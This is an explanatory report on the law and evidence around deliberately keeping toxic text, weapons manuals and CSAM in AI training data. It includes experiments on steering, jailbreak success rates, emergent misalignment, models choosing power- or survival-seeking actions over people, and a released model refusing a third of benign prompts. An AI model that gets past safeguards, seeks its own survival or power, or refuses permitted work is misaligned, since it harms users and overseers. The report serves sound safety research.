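# Legal and ethical limits on deliberately training AI with harmful content for safety

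## What deliberate training on harmful content involves

Deliberate inclusion means knowingly keeping harmful material in an AI model's training data, or adding it, for a safety reason. Developers gather much of their data by crawling the web, and a crawl collects whatever people have posted. Suppose a developer finds in one crawl a thread of racist forum posts, a manual for building a weapon, and an image that a scanner has flagged as suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM). An engineer proposes keeping some of it. The engineer argues that a model trained on racist abuse may recognise abuse more reliably, and that it is hard to build a detector without examples of what it should detect. The developer has to decide which of this material, if any, it may keep.

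The common practice is to filter out harmful content rather than deliberately include it. Filtering means removing chosen material from a dataset before training a model on it, and developers of large models routinely do some. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers filtered sexual content and sensitive personal information out of its training data, then added a separate round of safety training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, rates filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities. It also notes that filters are costly to run on huge datasets, make errors, and can lower the quality of the remaining data, and that whether a text is harmful depends on its context. Advocates of deliberate inclusion object more strongly, arguing that some harmful material does more good if it stays in the training data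 than if it is removed.

### Where harmful material enters training

Developers build a general-purpose model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns patterns from a very large general dataset, and this stage often takes the most computing power. In post-training, developers use smaller curated datasets and feedback to shape how the model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this later stage fine-tuning and compares it to teaching a student through practice.

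In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Racist posts in the data therefore teach it to continue racist posts, and it may memorise a weapons manual almost word for word if the manual appears many times. Beam's developers removed duplicate passages to reduce that kind of memorisation. But racist posts can also help a model distinguish abuse from ordinary speech. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with very little moderation, to a clean pretraining dataset. They hoped that a model with a more distinct internal representation of toxicity would be easier to steer away from it afterwards. One reason for trying this was that, in earlier studies, post-training seemed to bypass the mechanism that produces toxic text without removing it.

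In post-training, harmful material usually appears inside an example of how to respond to it. The developer shows the model a dangerous request followed by a refusal, or two answers with the worse one marked as rejected. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) moved such lessons into pretraining. They scored web text for harmfulness and turned the worst of it into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. They also used recontextualisation, which means rewriting harmful text as educational, critical or refusing text and training on the new version instead. One web page displaying a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. A model can learn from the conversation without processing the original page, though somebody has to hold the page to rewrite it. In other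 passages, they inserted a tag marking the text as potentially unsafe, so that the model would learn to associate the tag with harmful content and could later avoid it. This tagging is a form of deliberate inclusion, since the harmful words stay in the data.

Developers train safety classifiers to recognise harmful material, not to produce it. Maini and colleagues built one from 10,000 examples labelled by the language model GPT-4, then used it to filter 600 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. The classifier learned from harmful examples so that a larger model could train on fewer of them. A classifier trained on harmful images is also less open to misuse than an image generator trained on them, because it returns a score or a label, while the generator could generate similar images.

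Evaluation means checking a model's behaviour before or after release. Developers may send a chatbot harmful requests and count how often it complies, or run a classifier on harmful items that were not in its training data and count how many it misses. The model does not learn from evaluation material as long as developers keep it out of the training set. They still have to obtain and store the material, which is a serious obstacle for CSAM. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that no standard CSAM evaluation dataset exists, because researchers may not lawfully access the images.

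### Storing, training, testing and releasing

Laws usually regulate specific acts by a developer rather than the "use" of harmful material in general, and permission for one act does not extend to another.

Developers store harmful content before they train on it. Knowingly holding some material is a crime, called a possession offence, whatever the holder does with it. A developer who keeps such a file for a later training run may therefore have broken the law even if the run never happens.

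Lawmakers have begun to regulate AI models separately from the images used to train them. Britain already banned making, holding and distributing child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which was not yet in force when the Act passed, adds an offence of making or adapting a program or other "thing" for creating them. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, the offence targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. Kale and colleagues report that platforms in the United States may in certain cases extract embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a file, from child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they detect on their own services and train detection tools on those embeddings. Direct access to the images would require a partnership with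 the police or with a hotline, a body authorised to receive and hold reports of CSAM.

A test that exposes a dangerous model may create illegal material. American law forbids intentionally generating CSAM, so developers either test with harmless stand-in concepts or avoid such tests altogether. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, the Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote that existing British law blocked companies from testing whether a model could produce CSAM, or exposed them to significant legal risk if they tried. The government responded with a legal "testing defence" for authorised people who carry out such checks. Developers with clean training data also have reason to want these tests, because *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image models can combine individually safe pictures into unsafe ones.

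Hotlines such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain may hold CSAM, and Kale and colleagues list hotlines among the bodies that may train AI on it. However, hotlines are not allowed to test whether an image generator can produce it. Law enforcement agencies may do both the training and the testing, but often lack the money or technical staff.

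Releasing can mean publishing the dataset, publishing the model, or offering the model as a service. Publishing a dataset distributes every item in it, including any that nobody noticed. Developers also permanently lose control of an open-weight model once they release it, because anyone can download and retrain its parameters. Kale and colleagues report that offenders already retrain open models on CSAM using their own computers. The new British Act accordingly makes it an offence to supply an abuse-image generator, as well as to make or possess one.

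A federal appeals court drew the same distinction in a recent American prosecution. The government charged Steven Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of children that he had allegedly made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and with sending such images to a minor. It conceded that the images in the charges depicted no actual child. Writing for the court in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Judge Lee (2026) upheld the dismissal of the possession charge because Supreme Court precedent protects the private possession of obscene material at home. The other charges stood, as did the older rule that governments may ban possession of images of actual children. The ruling probably offers an AI developer little protection, because a company's servers are not a home.

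### Deliberate inclusion and accidental presence

Harmful material often reaches a training set without anyone choosing it. In its child safety report for 2025, Amazon disclosed that it had scanned billions of publicly available items and flagged 1,098,047 as possible CSAM. It removed them before training its models and reported them to NCMEC. Human reviewers later confirmed only 4,376, or about four in every thousand. In an April letter to Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) said that it removes and reports any CSAM it encounters in public web data. On its *Generative AI (GAI)* page, NCMEC counts more than 12,000 other reports from 2025 in which companies indicated that they had identified CSAM in training data.

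If the developer's scanner is as imprecise as Amazon's was, the suspected image is probably not CSAM, and the flag alone hardly amounts to knowledge that it is. But a developer who sees the flag and leaves the image in place has made a decision, and can no longer call its presence an accident.

Text is harder to divide this way, because developers know in general terms that a web crawl contains hateful and dangerous writing. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) observes that most language-model pretraining relies on simple filters, which look for particular web addresses or explicit profanity and remove only a small amount of harmful content. A developer who accepts what remains is tolerating harmful text, but is deliberately including it only if they know what the material is and keep it to make something safer.

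Some developers have another motive for filtering lightly. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a 2026 scaling study, found that large models with enough training benefit from web text that standard filters would reject as low-quality.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports a gain in general capability from keeping data that is mostly irrelevant or low-quality rather than dangerous. A developer may have good commercial reasons to keep such text, but those reasons do not justify keeping racist abuse or a weapons manual on safety grounds.

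### Three classes of material

How much freedom a developer has depends first on the legal status of the material.

| Legal status | Example | What it means for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| A crime to possess, almost regardless of purpose | A photograph of a real child's sexual abuse | A good motive does not make it lawful to keep the file |
| Lawful to hold only for certain purposes, or restricted in distribution | A weapons manual useful to terrorists, in Britain | The reason for holding it, or the people who receive it, can decide the matter |
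| Lawful to hold but harmful | Racist forum posts, in most countries | The law on possession leaves the choice largely to the developer |

CSAM is an extreme case. Kale and colleagues describe it as the only media that is illegal to create, possess or distribute in the United States. They compare it with classified documents, which people with the right security clearance may read, and with medical records, which privacy law restricts. Neither is subject to the same combination of limits on access, testing and generation. The strictest rules can cover text as well as pictures. The UK government cites an existing offence of possessing any item that contains advice on abusing children sexually, so possession offences may be relevant even to a developer with a text-only dataset.

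The legality of possessing a weapons manual can vary by country. British terrorism law requires anyone who holds a document useful to terrorists to have a reasonable excuse, while a person in the United States may usually keep the same manual without one. A developer that copies a dataset to data centres in several countries may therefore have to follow several sets of rules for the same file.

Lawful material poses a different problem, because people and filters disagree about what counts as harmful. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, a 2026 audit, compared pretraining data filters with guardrail models, which are safety classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

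*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) describes an advertisement for cannabis sweets that passed the pretraining filters, although two guardrail models rated it unsafe and a third rated it controversial. Human annotators also marked 76 sentences as practical information worth keeping. One annotator warned that deleting a particular sentence would deprive people with a medical condition of health information. A developer who keeps such text may be correcting a filter's mistake, and does not need a special argument for including harmful material.

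### The inclusion argument

For material that really is harmful, a developer who wants to keep it for safety's sake has to defend five claims. Together they make up the inclusion argument:

1. Benefit: the material makes the model or detector safer.
2. Necessity: nothing less harmful would do as well.
3. Lawfulness: holding the material is lawful.
4. Containment: the developer can contain both the material and the resulting model.
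5. No wrong to others: using the material wrongs nobody.

The argument works only if all five premises hold for the particular material and the particular use. Evidence that hateful posts improve a classifier does not show that they improve a chatbot, and permission to store a file does not necessarily allow the developer to release a model trained on it.

Even if harmful material works, a developer has to compare it with alternatives to show that it is necessary. These might include recontextualised text, a harmless stand-in, or hash matching, which compares files' digital fingerprints with those of known illegal files without anyone viewing them. Containment requires more than locked servers, because a model can reveal what it has learned and people who obtain its parameters can retrain it. The last premise is separate from legality, because a person whose abuse or humiliation appears in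 a dataset may have a complaint even where the law allows the developer to keep the material, and so may the worker who has to look at it.

The three finds in the crawl raise doubts about different premises. Holding the racist posts is lawful in most places, so the dispute is mainly about whether the posts help, whether rewritten versions would help as much, and what the developer owes to the people the posts attack. The obvious worry with the weapons manual is containment, since a model that has learned the instructions may be able to repeat them. If the suspected image proves to be CSAM and the developer has no legal authority to hold it, the argument fails at the third premise, even if the image would have improved a detector.

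## Whether harmful training data makes models safer

The main evidence that toxic text can make a language model safer comes from the 4chan experiment by Li and colleagues. Longpre and colleagues had earlier found that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made models less toxic, but also made them worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas. To avoid this tradeoff, Li and colleagues kept the toxic text and suppressed toxic output afterwards.

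### Toxicity as a direction inside a model

A language model converts text into lists of numbers, called activations. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so a researcher can estimate how toxic a text is by measuring how far its activations lie along the toxicity direction. But a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions overlap. If the toxicity direction lies close to the direction for slang, for example, pushing the model away from toxicity also pushes it away from slang.

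Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement. They define the entanglement of a concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept *j*:

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all j ≠ i

Each v is a vector of length one. An entanglement of 0 means the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as one of them.

They first studied a toy model that had to represent twelve features in four dimensions. They calculated that average entanglement in such a model cannot fall below 0.43, and found it was about 0.8 in the models they trained. A feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, but became less so as they added examples of it. This suggested that training on a carefully cleaned dataset leaves a model with a toxicity direction that overlaps heavily with harmless concepts.

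They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about one billion parameters. Every version got the same amount of clean text from C4, a filtered web crawl. They added 4chan posts in steps of five percentage points, from 0% to 25% of the data, so the versions with more 4chan data also trained on more text overall. The total rose from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

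To see how well each model represented toxicity, Li and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on the activations of its 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between words. They used 8,960 statements from Toxigen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about 13 demographic groups. Probes on the 25% model were only about one percentage point more accurate on average than probes on the clean model. But the 25% model also had more heads whose probes were very accurate, which mattered more because the steering method they used next relies only on the best heads.

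### Steering the model away from toxicity

The steering method, inference-time intervention, shifts the activations of the 30 most accurate heads away from toxicity as the model generates text, without changing the model's parameters. Li and colleagues tried three strengths on 3,000 prompts from Toxigen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic completions. An automatic rater, Perspective API, scored the output's toxicity from 0 to 100. The researchers also measured each model's loss, or how badly it predicted ordinary web text, because heavy steering can damage a model's general ability.

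Lower numbers are better in every column:

| Training data | Steering | Toxigen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
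| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model, but with steering it was less toxic at every strength. Toxicity under steering was lowest when 4chan data made up 10% of the training data. At higher shares it rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

The comparison is less favourable to the 4chan model when loss is included, because medium and strong steering damaged it more than the clean model. The 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering have similar losses, at 2.85 and 2.88. At those settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on Toxigen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). The two benchmarks may disagree because Li and colleagues also used Toxigen statements to locate toxicity inside the models.

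The benefit extended beyond steering to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. After this training, the clean model scored 38.86 on Toxigen and the 10% model scored 27.45. Their RealToxicityPrompts scores were 29.67 and 13.02. The difference was much smaller after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, with Toxigen scores of 39.27 and 37.62. Commercial developers rely heavily on both kinds of training, so the preference result may matter more to them than the steering result.

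Li and colleagues also attacked four models with 200 automatically optimised jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the 10% model. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%. The gap between the steered models is 15 prompts out of 200, which chance could plausibly explain.

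Li and colleagues changed little except the toxic share of the training data, so they have reasonable evidence that toxic text can make toxicity easier to suppress in a small model. Their results don't show how much toxic text to include when training a much larger model, and they advise practitioners to find the right share by experiment. A larger model has more dimensions, so it may need fewer examples to represent toxicity distinctly. Many developers also start with web text less clean than C4, so they may already get much of the benefit without adding toxic text.

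The benefit also depends on someone applying the steering. A person who downloads an open-weight model can leave it out, and would then have a more toxic model than if the developer had trained it on clean data.

### Removing, rewriting and labelling

Maini and colleagues tested several ways of handling harmful web text in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), trained models on different mixtures, and gave them all safety post-training. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with.

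Straight after safety training, all the models refused almost everything. Maini and colleagues therefore fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems and tested them again. Harmless training of this kind often weakens a model's refusals, and a developer's customers may do it without any bad intent. The model pretrained on unaltered web text now complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. Each later row of the table shows the effect of one more change to the data:

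| Pretraining data | Attack success | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| All web text, unaltered | 38.8% | |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Plus rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Plus refusal dialogues based on text scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Plus moral lessons based on the same harmful text | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| Plus tagged harmful text and a safer way of generating | 8.4% | −11.6 |

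Removing unsafe text, with no other intervention, made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. But their very strict filter discarded everything with a score of 1 or more, including mildly sensitive material, and they acknowledge that training only on the safest text risks losing factual coverage. A filter that removed only the worst pages might have done better.

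The rewritten passages, refusals and moral lessons produced about three-fifths of the improvement, lowering attack success from 38.8% to 20.0%, and the model didn't have to train on the original harmful pages. This counts against the necessity premise for that part of the benefit. The exact contribution of each treatment is uncertain because Maini and colleagues added them in a fixed order, and a treatment might have helped more or less if it had come earlier.

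Only the last step, tagging, involves deliberately including harmful text. Maini and colleagues put the warning tag at about 5% of the positions in each harmful passage, and they also changed how the model generates text. Safe Beam Search, their generation method, develops several candidate continuations at once, estimates how likely each is to lead to the warning tag, and discards the riskier half. The fall from 20.0% to 8.4% therefore reflects both the tagged text and the search method.

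Tags seem to work only if the model learns them early. When Maini and colleagues pretrained a model in the standard way and introduced the tags during later instruction training, about 30% of attacks succeeded after the mathematics fine-tuning.

A model can also score well on such tests by refusing too much. Maini and colleagues checked for this with 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful, and found no increase in refusals. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used other tests in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* and found that the released model refused 33.2% of benign prompts, while their own models refused between 13.6% and 17.2%. When they replaced the released model's post-training with their own, it refused only 17.3% of benign prompts, but attacks on it succeeded more often, so some of its apparent safety was probably indiscriminate refusal.

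### When to introduce the material

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, by five of the Safety Pretraining researchers, reused that project's datasets and varied when the safety interventions began. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Some models received the rewritten text, refusals and tags from the beginning. Others trained on safe text alone for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, and a third group trained on safe text throughout.

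With ordinary text generation, the safest models before any post-training were those that began with safe text and had the other material added after 20% or 60% of training. Models trained only on safe text were the least safe. After mathematics fine-tuning, adding the other material at about 20% worked best. With Safe Beam Search, however, models did best if their training included tagged text from the beginning. The researchers think that a long period of training helps a model associate the tag with harmful content more reliably.

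These results agree with the earlier finding that safe text alone is not enough, but they do not come from an independent group. The models that started earlier also saw more rewritten and tagged text, so timing was not the only difference. The researchers point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of this text, which suggests that timing has its own effect.

A developer who generates text in the ordinary way could wait until a fifth of the way through pretraining to add this material. Waiting would not reduce the work of collecting and storing the harmful originals, but it would give the developer time to review them.

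### Tests on larger models

No one seems to have directly repeated the 4chan experiment at a larger scale. The closest studies use bigger models but different kinds of text.

Minder and colleagues trained models of up to three billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They kept harmful documents in the data and inserted short first-person comments in which an AI assistant responds to the text in light of a written set of values. They also added comments to an equal amount of harmless text, so that the assistant would not appear only beside harmful material. They trained other models on the same documents without comments, or on data with the harmful documents filtered out.

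The models with comments throughout pretraining resisted jailbreaks better than both the untouched and the filtered models, and followed the written values more closely. In moral dilemmas about AI conduct, the three-billion-parameter version chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the untouched model. The difference was about two points for a smaller pair of models, so the method may become more useful as models grow.

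In one variation, Minder and colleagues let a smaller model read the harmful documents and trained it to write the comments, but not to predict the documents themselves. Most of the improvement in following the written values disappeared, so learning to predict the harmful text seems to have contributed something that the comments alone did not. This is the best evidence in these studies that original harmful text can be useful, though it comes from one comparison on the smaller model.

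When Minder and colleagues interfered with the internal direction associated with refusal, every model became easier to jailbreak, and the commented models lost the most resistance. Minder and colleagues suggest that a sharper internal representation of harm may give an attacker a clearer target. If so, the same property that helped Li and colleagues steer their model could also help someone steer an open-weight model toward harmful output.

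The largest of these experiments used models with 6.9 billion parameters. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied text about AI systems behaving well or badly. They gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served the AI's own power or survival at people's expense. The models' rates of choosing the bad action before post-training were:

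| Pretraining data | Questions related to the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

In this experiment removal helped, and good examples helped much more. The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so they are more like recontextualised text than a dataset with every mention of harm deleted. The benefit did not depend on the bad examples. When Tice and colleagues combined good examples with the filtered dataset, the model chose the bad action only 4% of the time on the related questions.

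After post-training, the model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary text, a surprising result that favours Li and colleagues. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the behaviour easier to target in post-training. However, the model trained on good examples, a less harmful alternative, was still the safest.

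### Refusing what a model has not learned

Advocates of deliberately including harmful training data sometimes argue that a model must understand dangerous material to refuse requests for it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed medical words and phrases from the training text, kept the rest of each document, and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on the result.

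The largest filtered model did about as well as chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Rathi and Radford estimate that a developer training on unfiltered data would need only one seven-thousandth as much computing power to predict medical text equally well. They then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The filtered model refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more questions on other subjects. A model trained on data from which they had removed whole documents did much worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

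Rathi and Radford explain the apparent contradiction with the 4chan experiment by arguing that the two tasks are different. A model that has seen very little medical text can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar, but toxic language mostly consists of familiar words, so the model has to judge how someone is using them. In support of this, their filtered models easily separated medical from non-medical text but struggled to tell neurology from the study of infectious disease.

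The argument that a model needs harmful data to understand harm is therefore stronger for racist abuse than for a weapons manual. A model may need to see some abuse to distinguish an insult from a report about one, but it can apparently learn to decline technical questions without knowing the answers.

### How harmful data can spread harm

The cases so far concern harmful text that someone hopes to counteract later, but harmful examples in post-training can make a model behave badly in many situations unrelated to those examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described this effect, called emergent misalignment, in models trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples. Tice and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues later found the same problem in realistic post-training.

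This is a serious difficulty for a developer who plans to include harmful answers as a lesson, because the model may learn to misbehave more generally even if the developer intends to teach it about only one kind of misconduct. Good pretraining may not prevent this. Tice and colleagues added stories of well-behaved AI to the pretraining data to protect models, but the protection failed.

Context can reduce the risk. In inoculation prompting, developers add an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training example. The model is then less likely to adopt the behaviour when nobody asks for it. Tice and colleagues count this among the best available defences. Refusal dialogues and warning tags also supply context, which may partly explain why labelled harmful text did better than raw text in the pretraining experiments.

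The timing of harmful training data also matters. When Tice and colleagues added stories of misbehaving AI only towards the end of pretraining, some models remained worse after post-training. Developers therefore cannot assume that later safety training will undo the effects of earlier training.

For image generators, more unsafe training data led to more unsafe output. *No Safe Dose* trained the same generator on datasets with different shares of violent, sexual or otherwise unsafe images. Nine-tenths of the test prompts were attempts to obtain unsafe pictures. With no unsafe images in the data, 16.6% of the pictures generated were unsafe. The figure rose to 20.6% when unsafe images made up 1.2% of the data, 25.5% at 5%, and 26.4% at 9.6%. With ordinary prompts, the rate stayed at about 1% for every model, so most users would not notice the difference.

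The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. Training on the same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output when the dataset held about eight million images, but 26.2% when it held one million. Filtering did not measurably reduce picture quality, but its benefit shrank after later training. When the researchers fine-tuned the cleanest model on a small set of safe, attractive pictures, its unsafe output rose to 25.3%, although it remained safer than the other models after the same fine-tuning.

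Unsafe training images had the strongest effect on nudity and sexual content, and no clear effect on hate or self-harm. An image generator has to learn what a naked body looks like, but a hateful picture may contain only ordinary objects in an offensive arrangement. The experiments did not test whether unsafe images make a generator easier to steer afterwards, so they neither support nor rule out an equivalent of Li and colleagues' result.

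### The limits of removal

Removing every image in a category from the training data would not guarantee that a model cannot produce such images, because image generators can combine concepts they learned separately. American law defines CSAM by two elements, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct, so a model trained on pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce CSAM without having seen any.

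For this reason, child-safety organisations recommend keeping images of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works by comparing more than 20 automatic methods of detecting children in captioned images. The best method found 94% of them. In a dataset of billions of images, a filter with that detection rate would miss millions of pictures of children.

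They then trained image generators on filtered data and tested whether the models could produce a child wearing glasses, a harmless stand-in for CSAM. Like CSAM, such an image combines a child with a feature that the model can learn from pictures of adults. Human raters judged whether each picture showed a child in glasses and estimated the child's age.

Creţu and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of attempts a user would need. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is:

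1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If one attempt in four succeeds, eleven attempts give a better than 95% chance of at least one success. The number of attempts needed is more informative than the success rate alone, because a persistent user can generate many pictures quickly. A filter that halves the success rate may only double the number of attempts needed.

After filtering, a user needed at most 12 prompts to obtain an image of a child wearing glasses with high probability. The filter had some effect, since the children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. But after someone retrained a filtered model on ordinary images of children, users needed roughly as few prompts as with an unfiltered one. Retraining could restore the concept even after perfect filtering. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filters give limited protection when the developer keeps control of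 the model, and none when the developer releases its parameters.

As a side effect, filtering also made the models worse at depicting playgrounds, and at depicting young women when prompted for a "woman" or "mother".

The figure of 12 prompts does not transfer directly to CSAM. Glasses are a small, common object, and other combinations might be easier or harder for a model to produce. The experiment is better evidence that a model can still combine the two concepts after partial removal than of how much effort an offender would need.

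This failure does not give a developer a reason to include CSAM either. Creţu and colleagues treat removing it as the minimum, since a well-trained model can reproduce what it was trained on. Their results support adding stronger measures, such as separating images of children from sexual content and controlling access to the model.

### What follows for generators and classifiers

The claim that training on harmful content makes text generators safer is plausible for toxic language and has some experimental support. The claim that this content is necessary is weaker. Recontextualised text and good examples account for much of the improvement in the larger studies, and none of the experiments compares steering a model trained on raw toxic text with steering one trained on recontextualised versions of the same text. A developer relying on Li and colleagues' result would need to run that comparison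 on its own model, test the model after further fine-tuning, and check how it behaves with the safeguards removed.

The case for training on harmful data is weakest for image generators, where the controlled experiment found a drawback and no offsetting benefit. It is also weak for specialised dangerous knowledge, because carefully removing that material made refusal easier to teach. A single rule for all harmful material would therefore be a poor fit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* announces future filters tailored to individual harms, which fits the evidence better.

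Safety classifiers need to be judged separately, because they can't learn the boundary between harmful and harmless text from harmless examples alone. Rathi and Radford trained their medical-text detector on equal amounts of medical and non-medical text. When the text is lawful, the claim that harmful training data improves safety is therefore much easier to defend for a classifier than for a chatbot.

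The general model underneath a classifier may not need to have also trained on harmful data. Rathi and Radford used a modest number of labelled examples to train probes on models that had been trained on almost no medical text. These probes separated medical from other text almost as well as probes on unfiltered models, and the remaining gap shrank as the models grew. A developer may be able to keep harmful examples in a small, controlled classifier dataset and out of the much larger pretraining dataset.

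A model may need to see more harmful text to make finer distinctions. Li and colleagues found that toxicity detection improved steadily as they raised the share of 4chan posts to 25%, even though 10% was best for steering. The right amount for a detector may therefore be too much for a generator. However, they tested a general language model, and a purpose-built classifier with good labelled examples might gain less.

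Harmful examples also do not settle what counts as harm. *No Safe Dose* ran four safety classifiers on the same pictures from its cleanest model, and the share rated unsafe ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. All four rated models trained on more unsafe images as worse, but they differed on what counted as unsafe, and adding more examples would not resolve that difference.

Because the legal definition of CSAM has two parts, a developer might be able to avoid training on the images themselves by combining a detector for children with a detector for sexual content, each trained on lawful material. Creţu and colleagues' results show how imperfect the detector for children would be, and they note that sexually explicit conduct is hard to define well enough to filter. A detector trained on actual CSAM might perform better, but only a body with legal authority to hold the images could test this.

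## Material that is a crime to possess

The US federal offence of possessing CSAM has no exception for developers who keep it to build a better detector, although they might persuade a prosecutor not to bring charges.

### The American offence

The main federal offence, in *§ 2252A* of the U.S. Code, applies to anyone who knowingly possesses a book, film, computer disk or "any other material that contains an image of child pornography". A dataset of a billion harmless pictures is therefore illegal to keep if its owner knows that it also contains CSAM. Prosecutors must also show a connection with interstate or foreign commerce, which an image from the internet will normally have.

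The U.S. Code's *§ 2256. Definitions for chapter* defines "child pornography" as a visual depiction of actual or simulated sexually explicit conduct that was made using a real person under 18, is a computer image indistinguishable from one of a real minor, or has been altered so that an identifiable minor appears to take part. The definition covers only visual material, so a written account of abuse falls outside it, although obscenity law may still apply.

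Possession carries up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the image shows a child under 12. Knowingly receiving an image is a separate offence that carries five to 20 years. A developer who deliberately downloads CSAM for a training set would probably commit both. Attempts and conspiracies carry the same penalties, so a team that agreed to collect such images could be liable before it obtained any. Anyone harmed by these offences can also sue for damages.

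The word "knowingly" protects a developer who has no idea that a crawl contains CSAM. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a similar offence requires knowledge both that the material is sexually explicit and that the person shown is a minor. But American courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge, so a developer who strongly suspects an image is CSAM, and avoids checking for that reason, may be treated as having known.

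A narrow defence exists for people who possessed fewer than three images. They must promptly and in good faith have either taken reasonable steps to destroy the images or reported them to the police and given the police access, without keeping the images or letting anyone else see them. An engineer who forwards a suspicious file to a colleague for a second opinion could lose the defence. The defence applies only to possession, so it does not help someone charged with receiving the same file.

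This defence is of little use to an AI company. Amazon's scans in 2025 found thousands of confirmed items, far above the defence's limit of two. A developer also has to retain an image to train on it, which the defence forbids.

Section 2252A contains no exception for research. Its only other defence requires defendants to show that everyone depicted was an adult, or that nobody used a real minor to make the image. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) notes that other provisions limit the liability of certain bodies, such as NCMEC, and that some detection research might need government approval. Companies that report CSAM also have limited rights to retain it under separate legislation, which has its own conditions.

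### Why the Constitution permits the ban

The First Amendment usually prevents American governments from punishing people for what they read or watch at home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had kept obscene films in his house. The Court held that states could regulate trade in obscene material but could not punish someone merely for possessing it at home.

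Under a legal test from 1973, a work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The Court treated CSAM differently in *New York v. Ferber* (1982), which concerned a man who had sold two films of young boys to an undercover police officer. As Lee explains in the *Anderegg* opinion, the justices upheld New York's ban even for material that was not obscene. Producers abuse children to make CSAM, and its circulation harms those children again because it is a permanent record of the abuse. Sales also give producers a reason to commit more abuse. The Court weighed these harms against the value of such images, which it thought was slight at best.

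*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended this reasoning to private possession, after police found four sexually explicit photographs of adolescents in Osborne's home. Georgia had defended its law by citing the effect of obscenity on Stanley's mind, whereas Ohio wanted to protect the victims by shrinking the market for the pictures. The Court accepted that banning possession could reasonably serve that aim. It is therefore settled that American governments can ban private possession of CSAM showing real children.

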